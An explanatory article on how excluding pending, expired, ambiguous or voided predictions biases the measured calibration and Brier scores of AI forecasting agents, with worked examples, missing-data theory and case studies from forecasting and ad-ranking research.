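# How excluding unresolved predictions distorts an AI agent's measured calibration

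## What does an AI agent's prediction record measure, and what can go unresolved?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as web search. Many agents attach probabilities to their predictions, for example an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold until March, or a 35% chance that a software fix will pass its tests. A prediction record lists all of an agent's forecasts, each with its probability, date, deadline and current status. As outcomes become known, people compare them with the probabilities and publish a score. They usually want to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the events it gives an 80% chance will happen.

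A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, and some outcomes are not known yet or never will be. The usual practice is to leave these forecasts out and average the scores of the rest. If the excluded forecasts differ from the scored ones, the published figure doesn't represent the whole record, and a reader may mistake an overconfident agent for a well-calibrated one, or the reverse.

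### Two kinds of forecast

Most research on forecasting agents concerns events in the outside world. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that forecast in finance, weather, health, energy and operations. It includes only systems whose language model contributes to a scored prediction about something that nobody has yet observed. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a typical test. It replays January to March 2026, giving agents real news articles day by day. The agents put probabilities on possible answers to 330 questions and revise them until each answer arrives.

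Agents also forecast their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the probability that an agent running on the same model would complete each of 100 software repair tasks. They asked before, during and after the attempt. When agents built on Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished repairs, they estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% of the repairs succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a much smaller model to estimate, at every step of a task, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

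People want such numbers to help them decide what to delegate. Kaddour and colleagues suggest using well-calibrated estimates to sort finished repairs, accepting those with high estimates automatically and sending those with low estimates to human reviewers. They warn that delegating this way becomes dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated. Hathidara considers the same decision during a task, where the options are to carry on, check something first, or pass control to a person. World Monitor, a service that makes forecasts about the world, offers a scorecard that other software can query, so that an agent can weight each forecast by the track record in its field.

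Agents also use their own prediction records. In one version of the set-up that Goel and colleagues tested, each day's instructions open with the agent's results so far: how many predictions it has made, how many have resolved, and its average score on the resolved ones. *ForecastCompass* (2026) describes a system that keeps a memory of forecasting lessons and revises it by comparing its original reasoning with a second look at tasks that have since resolved. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), the forecasting agent is trained with rewards based on outcomes. A record limited to resolved predictions can therefore distort the agent's later forecasts as well as mislead readers.

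### Calibration, the Brier score and skill

The calibration gap is the observed frequency minus the stated probability within a group of similar forecasts. If an agent makes 100 forecasts at 80% each and 60 of the events happen, the gap is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, so the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score measures error forecast by forecast. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

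$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of forecast $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, the 60 events that happened score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the other 40 score 0.8² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.28. This is worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by putting 50% on everything.

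The score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a way of checking weather forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% gets the best expected score by stating 60%. (Brier's own formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no events is half that.)

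The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts at probability $P_k$, of which a share $\bar y_k$ come true, and $\bar y$ is the share of all events that happen. Then

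$$B = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

Outcome uncertainty depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. Calibration error is the average squared calibration gap. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and it lowers the score. (Meteorologists call this last term "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.) Here are three agents facing the same 100 events, 60 of which happen:

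| Forecasts | Outcome uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% on all 100 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 events, of which 45 happen; 30% on the other 50, of which 15 happen | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

As Siegert points out, calibration error is also the amount by which the Brier score would fall if the observed frequency in each group replaced the stated probability. Moving the first agent from 80% to 60% lowers its score from 0.28 to 0.24, the lowest score that changing the stated probability can achieve. Agents often state probabilities such as 0.73 and 0.76, which analysts put in the same bin. The three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

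An agent that puts 60% on everything is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the events happen, even if it knows nothing about any particular event. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, and the other gives 50% every day. Over any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a suitable procedure can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology. For this reason Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score rather than with calibration alone.

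When Kaddour and colleagues had agents on GPT-5.2-Codex review finished repairs, the average size of the calibration gap in the agents' estimates of success was 0.42. A simple statistical rescaling of the same estimates cut it to 0.01. But rescaling didn't change the order of the estimates, which was poor. A successful repair ranked above a failed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rescaled estimates would look excellent on a calibration chart but would be of little use for deciding which repairs to check.

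The outcome uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments) score 0.086 on the ForecastBench benchmark, and the best language models of the time score 0.103. On questions where only 5% of the events happen, 0.103 would be a bad score, since forecasting 5% for every question would score about 0.048. Removing forecasts from a record also changes the mix of events, so it can change the score even if the agent is equally good at forecasting all of them.

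### How a prediction can stay unresolved

A prediction is resolved once a person or program settles it as true or false. Until then it is unresolved, and the reason it is unresolved matters.

A pending prediction is not yet due. FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, gives an example from FutureEval, a live tournament for forecasting bots. The question was which category nationwide readings of norovirus in wastewater would fall into on August 1, 2026. The company's bot had made its forecast and the tournament had stopped accepting new ones, but the forecast could not yet be scored. Such waits can be long. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later.

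An expired prediction has passed its deadline with no outcome recorded. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that a shipping line will restart a route by June 30. The date passes, the script that should have looked up the outcome crashes, and nobody runs it again. The prediction has expired, though anyone could still find out whether the route restarted in time.

A prediction is ambiguous when there is evidence about the outcome but it doesn't settle whether the prediction came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, gives the example of a market on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would be out of power. The market's rules defined this partly as something preventing him from fulfilling his duties, so it is unclear whether a broken elevator would count if it trapped him for thirty minutes and made him miss an important meeting. An agent that had given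 him a 5% chance of losing power would be nearly right or badly wrong depending on how somebody reads the rules.

A judge can also cancel, or void, a prediction. Suppose an agent gives a football team a 60% chance of winning on Saturday, but a storm forces the league to call off the match and the tournament's judge annuls the question. Forecasts about the agent's own work can also become void. If the maintainers of a set of coding tasks withdraw a task because its tests are broken, the agent's 85% forecast for that task has no outcome to be compared with. Unlike the question about the shipping route, the question about the cancelled match has no true answer that more effort could uncover.

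Finally, some predictions can't be scored because there is no way to observe the outcome. Vyborov, who runs a group of forecasting agents, describes a list of claims the agents rely on about facts they can't directly observe. One claim was that reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration had found no new safety signal in an intravenous form of the drug nimodipine. Outsiders can't normally see what reviewers have found while a review is under way, so a direct forecast on this claim might never resolve. The system instead judges each claim by how often the predictions that relied on it come true.

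These labels can be hard to tell apart in practice. A forecast marked as expired may really be an ambiguous one that nobody wanted to rule on, and a pending forecast may prove unmeasurable when its date arrives. Sometimes there is an outcome but no forecast. Hathidara enters 50% when the model fails to state a readable probability, and Goel and colleagues score a question zero if the agent makes no prediction, the same as if it abstains.

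### The resolved-only score

Let $r_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is resolved and 0 if it is not. The resolved-only Brier score is

$$B_{\text{resolved}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,(p_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i}$$

Unresolved predictions drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the score. Leaving them out of the numerator is hard to avoid, since they have no $y_i$. Suppose that only 70 of the 100 forecasts at 80% are resolved. The score is then the sum of 70 squared errors divided by 70, the same as if the other 30 forecasts had never been made. The calibration gap also excludes those 30, because the observed frequency becomes the number of events known to have happened divided by 70. How well the 70 represent the 100 depends on whether the other 30 come true at about the same rate.

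Dividing by 100 instead would not fix the problem, because it would give each unresolved forecast an error of zero, as if the agent had got it exactly right. Any denominator requires some assumption about the forecasts without outcomes, and the assumption is harder to notice than most when only resolved forecasts are counted.

Goel and colleagues average scores in two ways. The running score in the agent's instructions covers only resolved questions. Their published results cover all 330, and if a question has not yet resolved, they score the agent's current prediction against the eventual answer. They can do this because the simulation replays events whose answers are already known. Someone keeping a live record doesn't have those answers, and at that stage can at most publish the numbers of judged and pending forecasts next to the score, as World Monitor does.

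### The unresolved share in one deployed group

Vyborov's agents show how large the unresolved part of a live record can be. Seven agents, each with a field such as financial markets, geopolitics or biotech, have been forecasting since February 2026. Each makes 10 to 25 predictions every four hours and looks up outcomes for its older ones every two hours. By July they had logged 96,161 predictions and resolved 73,552, leaving 22,609 (23.5%) unresolved. The company's announcement, *New Research — A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026), reports a Brier score of 0.194 on the resolved predictions, compared with 0.250 for putting 50% on everything and 0.217 for always predicting the base rate. The unresolved predictions also don't contribute to the agents' improvement, because every feedback signal in the system depends on resolved outcomes.

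The primary paper is *A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System*, by Vyborov and Dmytro Filatov. Neither the announcement nor the article Vyborov published alongside the paper explains why the 22,609 predictions were unresolved. Some were certainly pending, because ten predictions from the newest part of the system were not due until September 2026 or later.

A rough calculation suggests that waiting could explain much more. The agents logged about 19,000 predictions a month, so 22,609 is around five weeks' output. At a steady pace, an average wait of five weeks between forecast and outcome would explain all 22,609. But if the average wait were one or two weeks, most of them would need another explanation, and neither account gives the spread of deadlines needed to decide between these possibilities. The 23.5% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of predictions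 that expired, proved ambiguous, went void or could not be measured, and the true share could be close to zero.

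## When does leaving predictions out change measured calibration?

Leaving out unresolved predictions changes measured calibration little if they would have come true about as often as resolved predictions with the same stated probability. Whether they would have depends on why their outcomes are missing. A script that crashes on random days loses the outcomes of good and bad forecasts alike. A script that searches the news will find the outcomes of most predictions that came true but miss many that didn't, because newspapers seldom report that an event did not happen.

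### Rubin's three kinds of missing outcome

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made data missing. The paper led to a classification of missing data by what affects a value's chance of being missing.

Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every prediction is equally likely to be missing its outcome. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a disk failure that erases a random tenth of the outcomes the agent has looked up.

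Outcomes are missing at random if their chance of being missing depends only on things the analyst has on record. In van Buuren's example, a scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the analyst knows which surface was used for each object, and on any one surface the failures are random. Suppose an agent forecasts share prices and drug trials, and its script finds every share price but only some of the trial results. If the record gives each forecast's field, and the script misses successful and failed trials equally often, the outcomes are missing at random. The name can be misleading, because nearly all the missing outcomes may be in one field.

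Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance that an outcome is missing still depends on what it was, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, a worn scale might fail to give a reading more often for heavier objects. Similarly, an agent might put 80% on two companies announcing a merger by June. If they announce one, a script finds the press release, but if they don't, there may be nothing to find, and the prediction expires.

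Whether gaps count as missing at random depends on what the record includes. If somebody deletes the column that gives each forecast's field, the missing drug-trial forecasts are no longer missing at random, because nobody can separate them from the share-price forecasts. The terms have also changed since Rubin's paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper never mentions "missing completely at random". Rubin's definition of "missing at random" concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, but most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, and several of them cited Rubin for it.

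### When exclusion does no harm

Take all the forecasts an agent makes at 80%. If those that come true and those that don't are equally likely to resolve, then the resolved ones come true at the same rate as the whole group, apart from chance. Leaving out the rest doesn't move the calibration gap. In symbols, the condition is

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p,\; r = 1) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid p)$$

where $r = 1$ means that the prediction has resolved. It must hold separately at each stated probability $p$.

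McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, reached much the same condition while studying search advertising at Google. Google uses predicted click rates to help decide which ads to show, and learns the true click rates only for the ads it shows. McMahan and Muralidharan observed that selection which depends only on the prediction can't disturb calibration, because calibration is measured separately at each predicted value. By the same reasoning, an operator who looks up outcomes only for forecasts above 70% still measures the gap at 80% correctly, but learns nothing about forecasts at or below 70%.

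This requirement is weaker than missing completely at random. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, consider systems where labels arrive late, such as fraud detection. They warn that ignoring cases with missing labels will in general bias a performance measure unless the labels are missing completely at random. Their warning does apply to the Brier score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 50 forecasts at 90%, of which 45 come true, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 come true. Its Brier score is 0.165. If every 90% forecast resolves but only 20 of the 60% forecasts do, 12 of them true, both groups still look perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score falls to 0.133, because 30 of the harder questions have dropped out.

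Missing at random, on the other hand, is not enough. Rubin showed that it lets an analyst ignore the missing-data process in certain model-based analyses, but a plain average over resolved predictions isn't one of them. Suppose the agent with two fields makes 100 forecasts at 80%. Of the 50 on share prices, 40 come true and all resolve. Of the 50 on drug trials, 20 come true, and the script finds only 20 results, 8 of them true. Within each field the gaps are random. Yet 48 of the 70 resolved forecasts came true, or 69%, when the figure for all 100 is 60%. (An analyst who knows the fields can repair this by counting each resolved trial two and a half times.)

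The distortion in that example arises because the agent gave 80% in both fields when the right probabilities were 80% and 40%. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising at Microsoft, proves that selection is harmless when it uses only information that the stated probability already fully reflects. If an agent were calibrated on share prices and on drug trials separately, most of its trial predictions could be excluded without changing its measured calibration.

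Many AI forecasting datasets rely on this condition without testing it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses 8,041 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events to train and test a model, after excluding every question that could not be resolved unambiguously. This exclusion doesn't distort measured calibration if the events in ambiguous questions happen as often as those in clear ones at the same stated probability. It seems at least as likely that they don't, since an event that clearly happened tends to leave clearer evidence than one that only partly happened.

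### The selection identity

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. For each forecast, let the error be $e_i = y_i - p_i$, the outcome minus the stated probability. The average error over all $N$ forecasts is the calibration gap $G$, and the average of $r_i$ is the share resolved, $f$:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \qquad f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The gap among resolved forecasts adds up only their errors and divides by how many there are. Dividing top and bottom by $N$ gives

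$$G_{\text{resolved}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i e_i}{\sum_i r_i} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i e_i}{f}$$

The covariance between error and being resolved measures whether the two go together. By definition it is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i e_i - Gf$$

So the average of $r_i e_i$ equals $Gf + \operatorname{Cov}(e, r)$. Putting that into the formula for the resolved gap gives

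$$G_{\text{resolved}} = G + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e, r)}{f}$$

If the covariance is positive, events that happen more often than the agent said are also more likely to resolve. The gap among resolved predictions is then higher than the true gap, which hides overconfidence in an agent that states high probabilities. If the covariance is zero, the two gaps are equal.

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) uses the same identity for averages of any kind, such as the share of voters who support a candidate, and traces it to Hartley and Ross (1954). The identity is algebraic, so it holds regardless of why outcomes are missing. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it doesn't cover errors such as a judge marking a false prediction true.

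Within a group of forecasts at the same probability, only the outcome varies, and the covariance becomes easier to read. Let $q$ be the share of the group that comes true, $a$ the share of true predictions that resolve, and $b$ the share of false ones that resolve. Then the covariance is $q(1-q)(a-b)$, and

$$G_{\text{resolved}} - G = \frac{q(1-q)(a-b)}{f}$$

The distortion grows with the difference between the two resolution rates. It is small when nearly all the events in the group turn out the same way. It is also small when nearly all the predictions resolve, because $a$ and $b$ are then both close to 1.

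Excluding annulled questions can hardly have affected measured calibration in Bosse and colleagues' set of automatically generated questions. Their system annulled only 5 of 1,499 questions, and 436 of the remaining 1,494 events (29.2%) happened. Including the five annulled questions would put the figure between 29.1% and 29.4%, depending on how many of those events happened. A human evaluator who checked 100 of the questions thought 3 should have been annulled, but the system had annulled only 1 of those, so doubtful rulings are a bigger worry in this dataset than missing ones.

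### The 100-prediction example

In the earlier example, an agent makes 100 forecasts at 80%, and 60 come true. True predictions might resolve 90% of the time and false ones only 40%, for example if a script searches for news of each event. In that case, 54 of the 60 true predictions and 16 of the 40 false ones would resolve.

| | Came true | Did not | Total | Share true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
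| Resolved | 54 | 16 | 70 | 77% | 0.177 |
| Unresolved | 6 | 24 | 30 | 20% | 0.520 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% | 0.280 |

The agent is overconfident by 20 points, but it looks well calibrated when only the resolved predictions are scored. On those, it says 80% and is right 77% of the time, and with 70 forecasts a three-point difference is well within chance. The identity gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.12, and dividing by the resolved fraction, 0.7, gives a shift of 0.171, which takes the gap from −0.20 to −0.029.

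Excluding the unresolved predictions improves the Brier score from 0.280 to 0.177, which takes it from worse than putting 50% on everything (0.25) to clearly better. In Murphy's three-part decomposition of the score, calibration error falls from 0.04 to about 0.001. Outcome uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.176, because 77% of the resolved events happened, compared with 60% of all 100. The fall in outcome uncertainty accounts for more than three-fifths of the total improvement, so even a reader who distrusted the calibration figure and looked only at the Brier score would get too good an impression of the agent.

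There is a shortcut for working out the resolved frequency. Selection multiplies the odds of an event by the ratio of the two resolution rates:

$$\frac{q_{\text{resolved}}}{1-q_{\text{resolved}}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The odds among all 100 predictions are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the ratio of the two resolution rates, 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, gives odds of 3.375 among the resolved predictions, which is 54 to 16. Only that ratio matters, not the overall share resolved. Somani and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items that all score 10%, of which 100 are positive. A filter keeps 200 items, 40 of them positive, so 20% of the kept items are positive. The filter discards 80% of the items, compared with 30% in the running example, but the ratio is again 2.25 because it keeps 40% of the positive items and about 18% of the others.

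With this ratio, the shift is largest in the middle of the scale. Events that happen 40% of the time appear to happen 60% of the time, while events that happen 95% of the time appear to happen 98%. The curve on a calibration chart drawn from resolved predictions would therefore be well above the true curve in the middle and close to it at the ends.

Researchers sometimes select on the outcome deliberately. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war. It recommends collecting every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting for the imbalance. This correction is possible because such selection shifts the log odds by the same amount for every observation, as *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities*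 (2007) sets out. Even a uniform shift can mislead if uncorrected. In an example about oatmeal and disease in *Local case-control sampling* (2013), the shift changes how much each group of people counts in a fitted model, which reverses the estimated effect of oatmeal. King and Zeng's researchers can correct for the shift because they choose their own sampling rates or know how common war is, but the operator of a forecasting agent usually knows neither $a$ nor $b$.

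### A calibrated agent can look miscalibrated

Dropping unresolved predictions can also make an agent look worse calibrated, unlike in the running example. Suppose the agent is perfectly calibrated, so that 80 of its 100 forecasts at 80% come true, and that 90% of true predictions and 40% of false ones still resolve. Then 72 true predictions and 8 false ones resolve. The agent is right on 90% of its resolved 80% forecasts, so it looks underconfident by 10 points. Its Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.10 even though its measured calibration gets worse.

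The effect reverses for predictions that things will stay as they are. If an agent forecasts that a ceasefire will hold until March, a breakdown is reported immediately, but a ceasefire that holds may produce no article that a script can match to the question. Suppose false predictions now resolve 90% of the time and true ones 40%. Of the calibrated agent's 100 forecasts, 32 true ones and 18 false ones resolve. The agent appears to be right only 64% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.256 is slightly worse than it would get by answering 50% to every question.

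| 100 forecasts at 80% | True ones that resolve | False ones that resolve | Gap, all | Gap, resolved | Brier, all | Brier, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 come true | 90% | 40% | −20 points | −3 points | 0.280 | 0.177 |
| 80 come true | 90% | 40% | 0 | +10 points | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| 60 come true | 40% | 90% | −20 points | −40 points | 0.280 | 0.400 |
| 80 come true | 40% | 90% | 0 | −16 points | 0.160 | 0.256 |

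Excluding unresolved predictions can also rank agents in the wrong order. If an overconfident agent and a calibrated agent both forecast merger announcements, where true predictions resolve more often than false ones, the overconfident agent shows a calibration gap of 3 points and the calibrated agent a gap of 10. Ranking them by this gap would put the overconfident agent first, though the Brier score would still rank them correctly. If the overconfident agent forecasts mergers and the calibrated agent forecasts ceasefires, the Brier score also ranks them incorrectly, giving the overconfident agent 0.177 and the calibrated agent 0.256 (lower is better).

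An agent that forecasts both kinds of event has both distortions in its record, and they may partly cancel. So if we know only that an operator drops unresolved predictions, and not which outcomes tend to resolve, we can't tell whether the published figure overstates or understates the agent's calibration. Deadlines also skew the resolved predictions toward those that came true, because a prediction can often come true before its deadline but usually can't fail until the deadline passes.

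### Inherited error, changed mix and within-group selection

Real records contain forecasts at many probabilities, and exclusion can then move the average gap in two ways. It can change how many forecasts come from each group, and it can change how often the forecasts within a group appear to come true. Somani and colleagues separate these from the error that was there before anyone dropped anything. For group $k$, let $w_k$ be its share of all forecasts and $v_k$ its share of resolved forecasts, and let $g_k$ and $h_k$ be its calibration gaps among all and among resolved forecasts. Then

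$$G_{\text{resolved}} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k g_k}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,g_k}_{\text{changed mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k v_k (h_k - g_k)}_{\text{within-group selection}}$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only $\sum_k v_k h_k$, which is the average gap over resolved forecasts.

Suppose the agent in the running example also makes 100 forecasts at 30%, of which 30 come true. Of these 100 forecasts, 30 resolve and 9 of those are true, so exclusion doesn't change this group's measured calibration. The average gap over all 200 forecasts is −10 points, the inherited error. The overconfident 80% forecasts make up half of the full record but 70 of the 100 resolved forecasts, so the change in mix adds (0.7 − 0.5) × (−20) = −4 points. Selection within the 80% group raises that group's gap by 17.1 points, which adds 0.7 × 17.1 ≈ 12 points overall. The average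 gap among resolved forecasts is therefore −10 − 4 + 12 = −2 points.

Inherited error comes from the agent's own forecasts, and rescaling the agent's probabilities can reduce it. An analyst can undo the changed mix by weighting each group by its share of the full record. This requires only the stated probabilities, which a complete record includes even for unresolved forecasts. Within-group selection is harder to correct because it depends on the outcomes of unresolved forecasts, which nobody has recorded. Somani and colleagues note that it can arise even when the original forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

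The three parts add up only for the average signed gap. Overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every group is well calibrated. Wide bins can also make a change in the mix of forecasts look like within-group selection. For example, this can happen in a bin from 70% to 80% if the agent's 71% forecasts are accurate and its 79% forecasts are badly overconfident.

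### Calibration when the discarded outcomes are known

Measuring within-group selection directly requires the outcomes of the discarded items, which forecasting records rarely include but the Microsoft study has. In that study, a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search query. Filters then remove some ads, and the rest enter an auction for space on the page. Clicks can't be used to judge ads that never appeared, so Somani and colleagues used relevance judgments made under fixed criteria, which cover both seen and unseen ads. This let them check the same model's calibration before and after filtering.

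A 20-day experiment sampled 25,000 ads per stage in each of two regions. Before filtering, the average size of the calibration gap across 50 bins was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in the other. After filtering, it was 7.84 and 8.09, although the model had not changed. Among the highest scores, the share of relevant ads fell 6 to 24 points short of the stated probability.

The average gap after filtering splits as follows, in percentage points (rounding makes the parts add up slightly off):

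| Region | Inherited error | Changed mix | Within-group selection | Gap after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Among ads with similar scores, the filters tended to keep the less relevant ones. This within-group selection accounts for all of the gap in the first region and about nine-tenths of it in the second. You could not have detected it by checking the model's output alone or by any reweighting of score groups.

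Somani and colleagues then rescaled the scores to fit the ads that survive filtering, which cut the calibration error before the auction by 60% and 71%. This makes sense for an auction, which only uses surviving ads. It would be wrong for a forecasting agent, because people rely on its forecasts before anyone knows which will resolve. Suppose 90% of the calibrated agent's resolved 80% forecasts came true, and it raised all its 80% forecasts to 90% to match. It would then be overconfident by 10 points.

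Rescaling predictions to match a selected record may also never settle on stable values. McMahan and Muralidharan describe two ads with the same predicted click rate, but people would click on one 70% of the time and the other 10%. When the prediction is 50% or more, the auction shows both ads, and the observed rate is 40%. If Google lowers the prediction to 40%, the weaker ad disappears and the observed rate rises to 70%. Raising the prediction to 70% brings the weaker ad back, and the observed rate returns to 40%. The same could happen to an agent if its operator decides which outcomes to look up partly based on the agent's stated probabilities.

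Because the Microsoft logs are private, Somani and colleagues also simulated filtering on two public datasets, one of 6.7 million video recommendations and one of 16.5 million ads. They calibrated a model that predicts clicks, then trained a second model to predict a related outcome, either a long viewing or a purchase. In each run they kept about 10% of the items. When they ignored the second model's ranking, the gap didn't change. When they favoured the items it ranked highest or lowest, and both models had the same information, the gap changed by 39 to 81 basis points. When the second model had information that the click model lacked, the gap on the ad data rose by 680 basis points if they favoured the top of the ranking and fell by 770 if they favoured the bottom. On the video data it rose in both cases, by 88 and 38 basis points, so knowing which items a filter favours isn't always enough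 to predict the direction of the error.

None of this evidence comes from forecasting agents, so the eight-point error at Microsoft is a poor guide to how large the error would be in a given prediction record. The researchers designed the simulated filters themselves and discarded nine items in ten, whereas most records keep the majority of their predictions. A forecast may also wait months for its outcome, while a relevance judgment is available as soon as somebody makes it. The same mechanism probably does affect forecasts, though. Selection distorts measured calibration when it uses information about the outcome that the stated probability lacks, and whoever resolves a forecast has seen later news, which often includes the outcome itself.

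### Why resolved predictions cannot reveal the distortion

An analyst cannot calculate the covariance in the identity without outcomes for the discarded items. Meng explains that everything in the sample has $r = 1$, so the sample contains no direct information about how being recorded varies with the outcome. If it did, an analyst could calculate the exact error of any survey from the survey alone.

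Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved more generally, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that for any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the recorded data equally well. The two models usually differ in what they imply about the missing values. In the running example, the record contains 54 true predictions, 16 false ones and 30 unresolved. One explanation is that 60 came true and that true predictions resolve more often than false ones. Another is that about 77 came true and that every prediction had a 70% chance of resolving. Both explanations fit the record, so no statistical test on the 70 resolved predictions can distinguish them, but the agent is overconfident by 20 points under the first and by 3 under the second.

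Collecting more predictions doesn't help either. If the agent made 10,000 forecasts under the same conditions, 7,000 would resolve and 77% of those would be true, with a margin of error of about one point. The analyst would be much more confident of a figure that is 17 points too high. A random sample of eight forecasts, with every outcome known, would typically be off by about as much. Meng finds the same pattern in polling for the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between being a Trump voter and reporting it was around −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from about 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's support no better than a simple random sample of 400.

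The same arithmetic applies to Vyborov's agents, which had resolved 73,552 of 96,161 predictions. With that many outcomes, the chance error in an overall frequency near 50% is less than 0.4 percentage points. If true predictions were just five percentage points more likely to resolve than false ones, leaving out the unresolved predictions would add an error of about 1.6 points, roughly four times the chance error.

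Meng could estimate the correlation for Trump voters only because the true vote totals were known after the election. The nearest equivalent for a prediction record is to find out what happened in some of the unresolved cases. In the running example, if an operator checked a random ten of the 30 unresolved predictions, about two would be expected to have come true. If exclusion were harmless, the expected number would be about eight.

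## How do deadlines and early outcomes bias a record?

An operator usually can't tell whether leaving out unresolved predictions has raised or lowered a score, because nobody knows how often the true and the false ones resolve. Deadlines are an exception, because a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can come true early but can't fail early. If the operator scores everything that has resolved so far, predictions of this kind whose deadlines haven't passed are included in the average only if they have already come true.

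### Pending, missed or unchecked

Suppose that in January an agent gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June 30. If the bank hasn't cut rates by April, the prediction is pending. If it still hasn't cut them by July 1, the prediction is false. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) states this as a formal rule that the outcome is 0 once the scheduled date passes without the event. But if nobody has checked what the bank did, the outcome is just missing from the record.

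All three cases leave the same blank in the outcome column, so they are easy to confuse. A script might search for news of each predicted event, mark the prediction true if it finds any, and label everything else "expired" once the deadline passes. If the operator then drops the expired predictions, the agent's misses disappear from the record. In the running example of 100 forecasts at 80%, this would keep the 60 that came true and drop the 40 that didn't. The agent would appear to be right every time, with a Brier score of 0.04 instead of 0.28, and would look underconfident by 20 points when it is actually overconfident by 20.

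Counting every expired prediction as false without checking is also wrong, though often less so. In the version of the example where 54 predictions resolve true and 16 resolve false, 6 of the other 30 also came true. Counting all 30 as false gives an observed frequency of 54% and a gap of −26 points. The true gap is −20, and leaving the 30 out gives −3. Counting expired predictions as false works better when the search for outcomes rarely misses an event that happened, so somebody should check at least a sample first.

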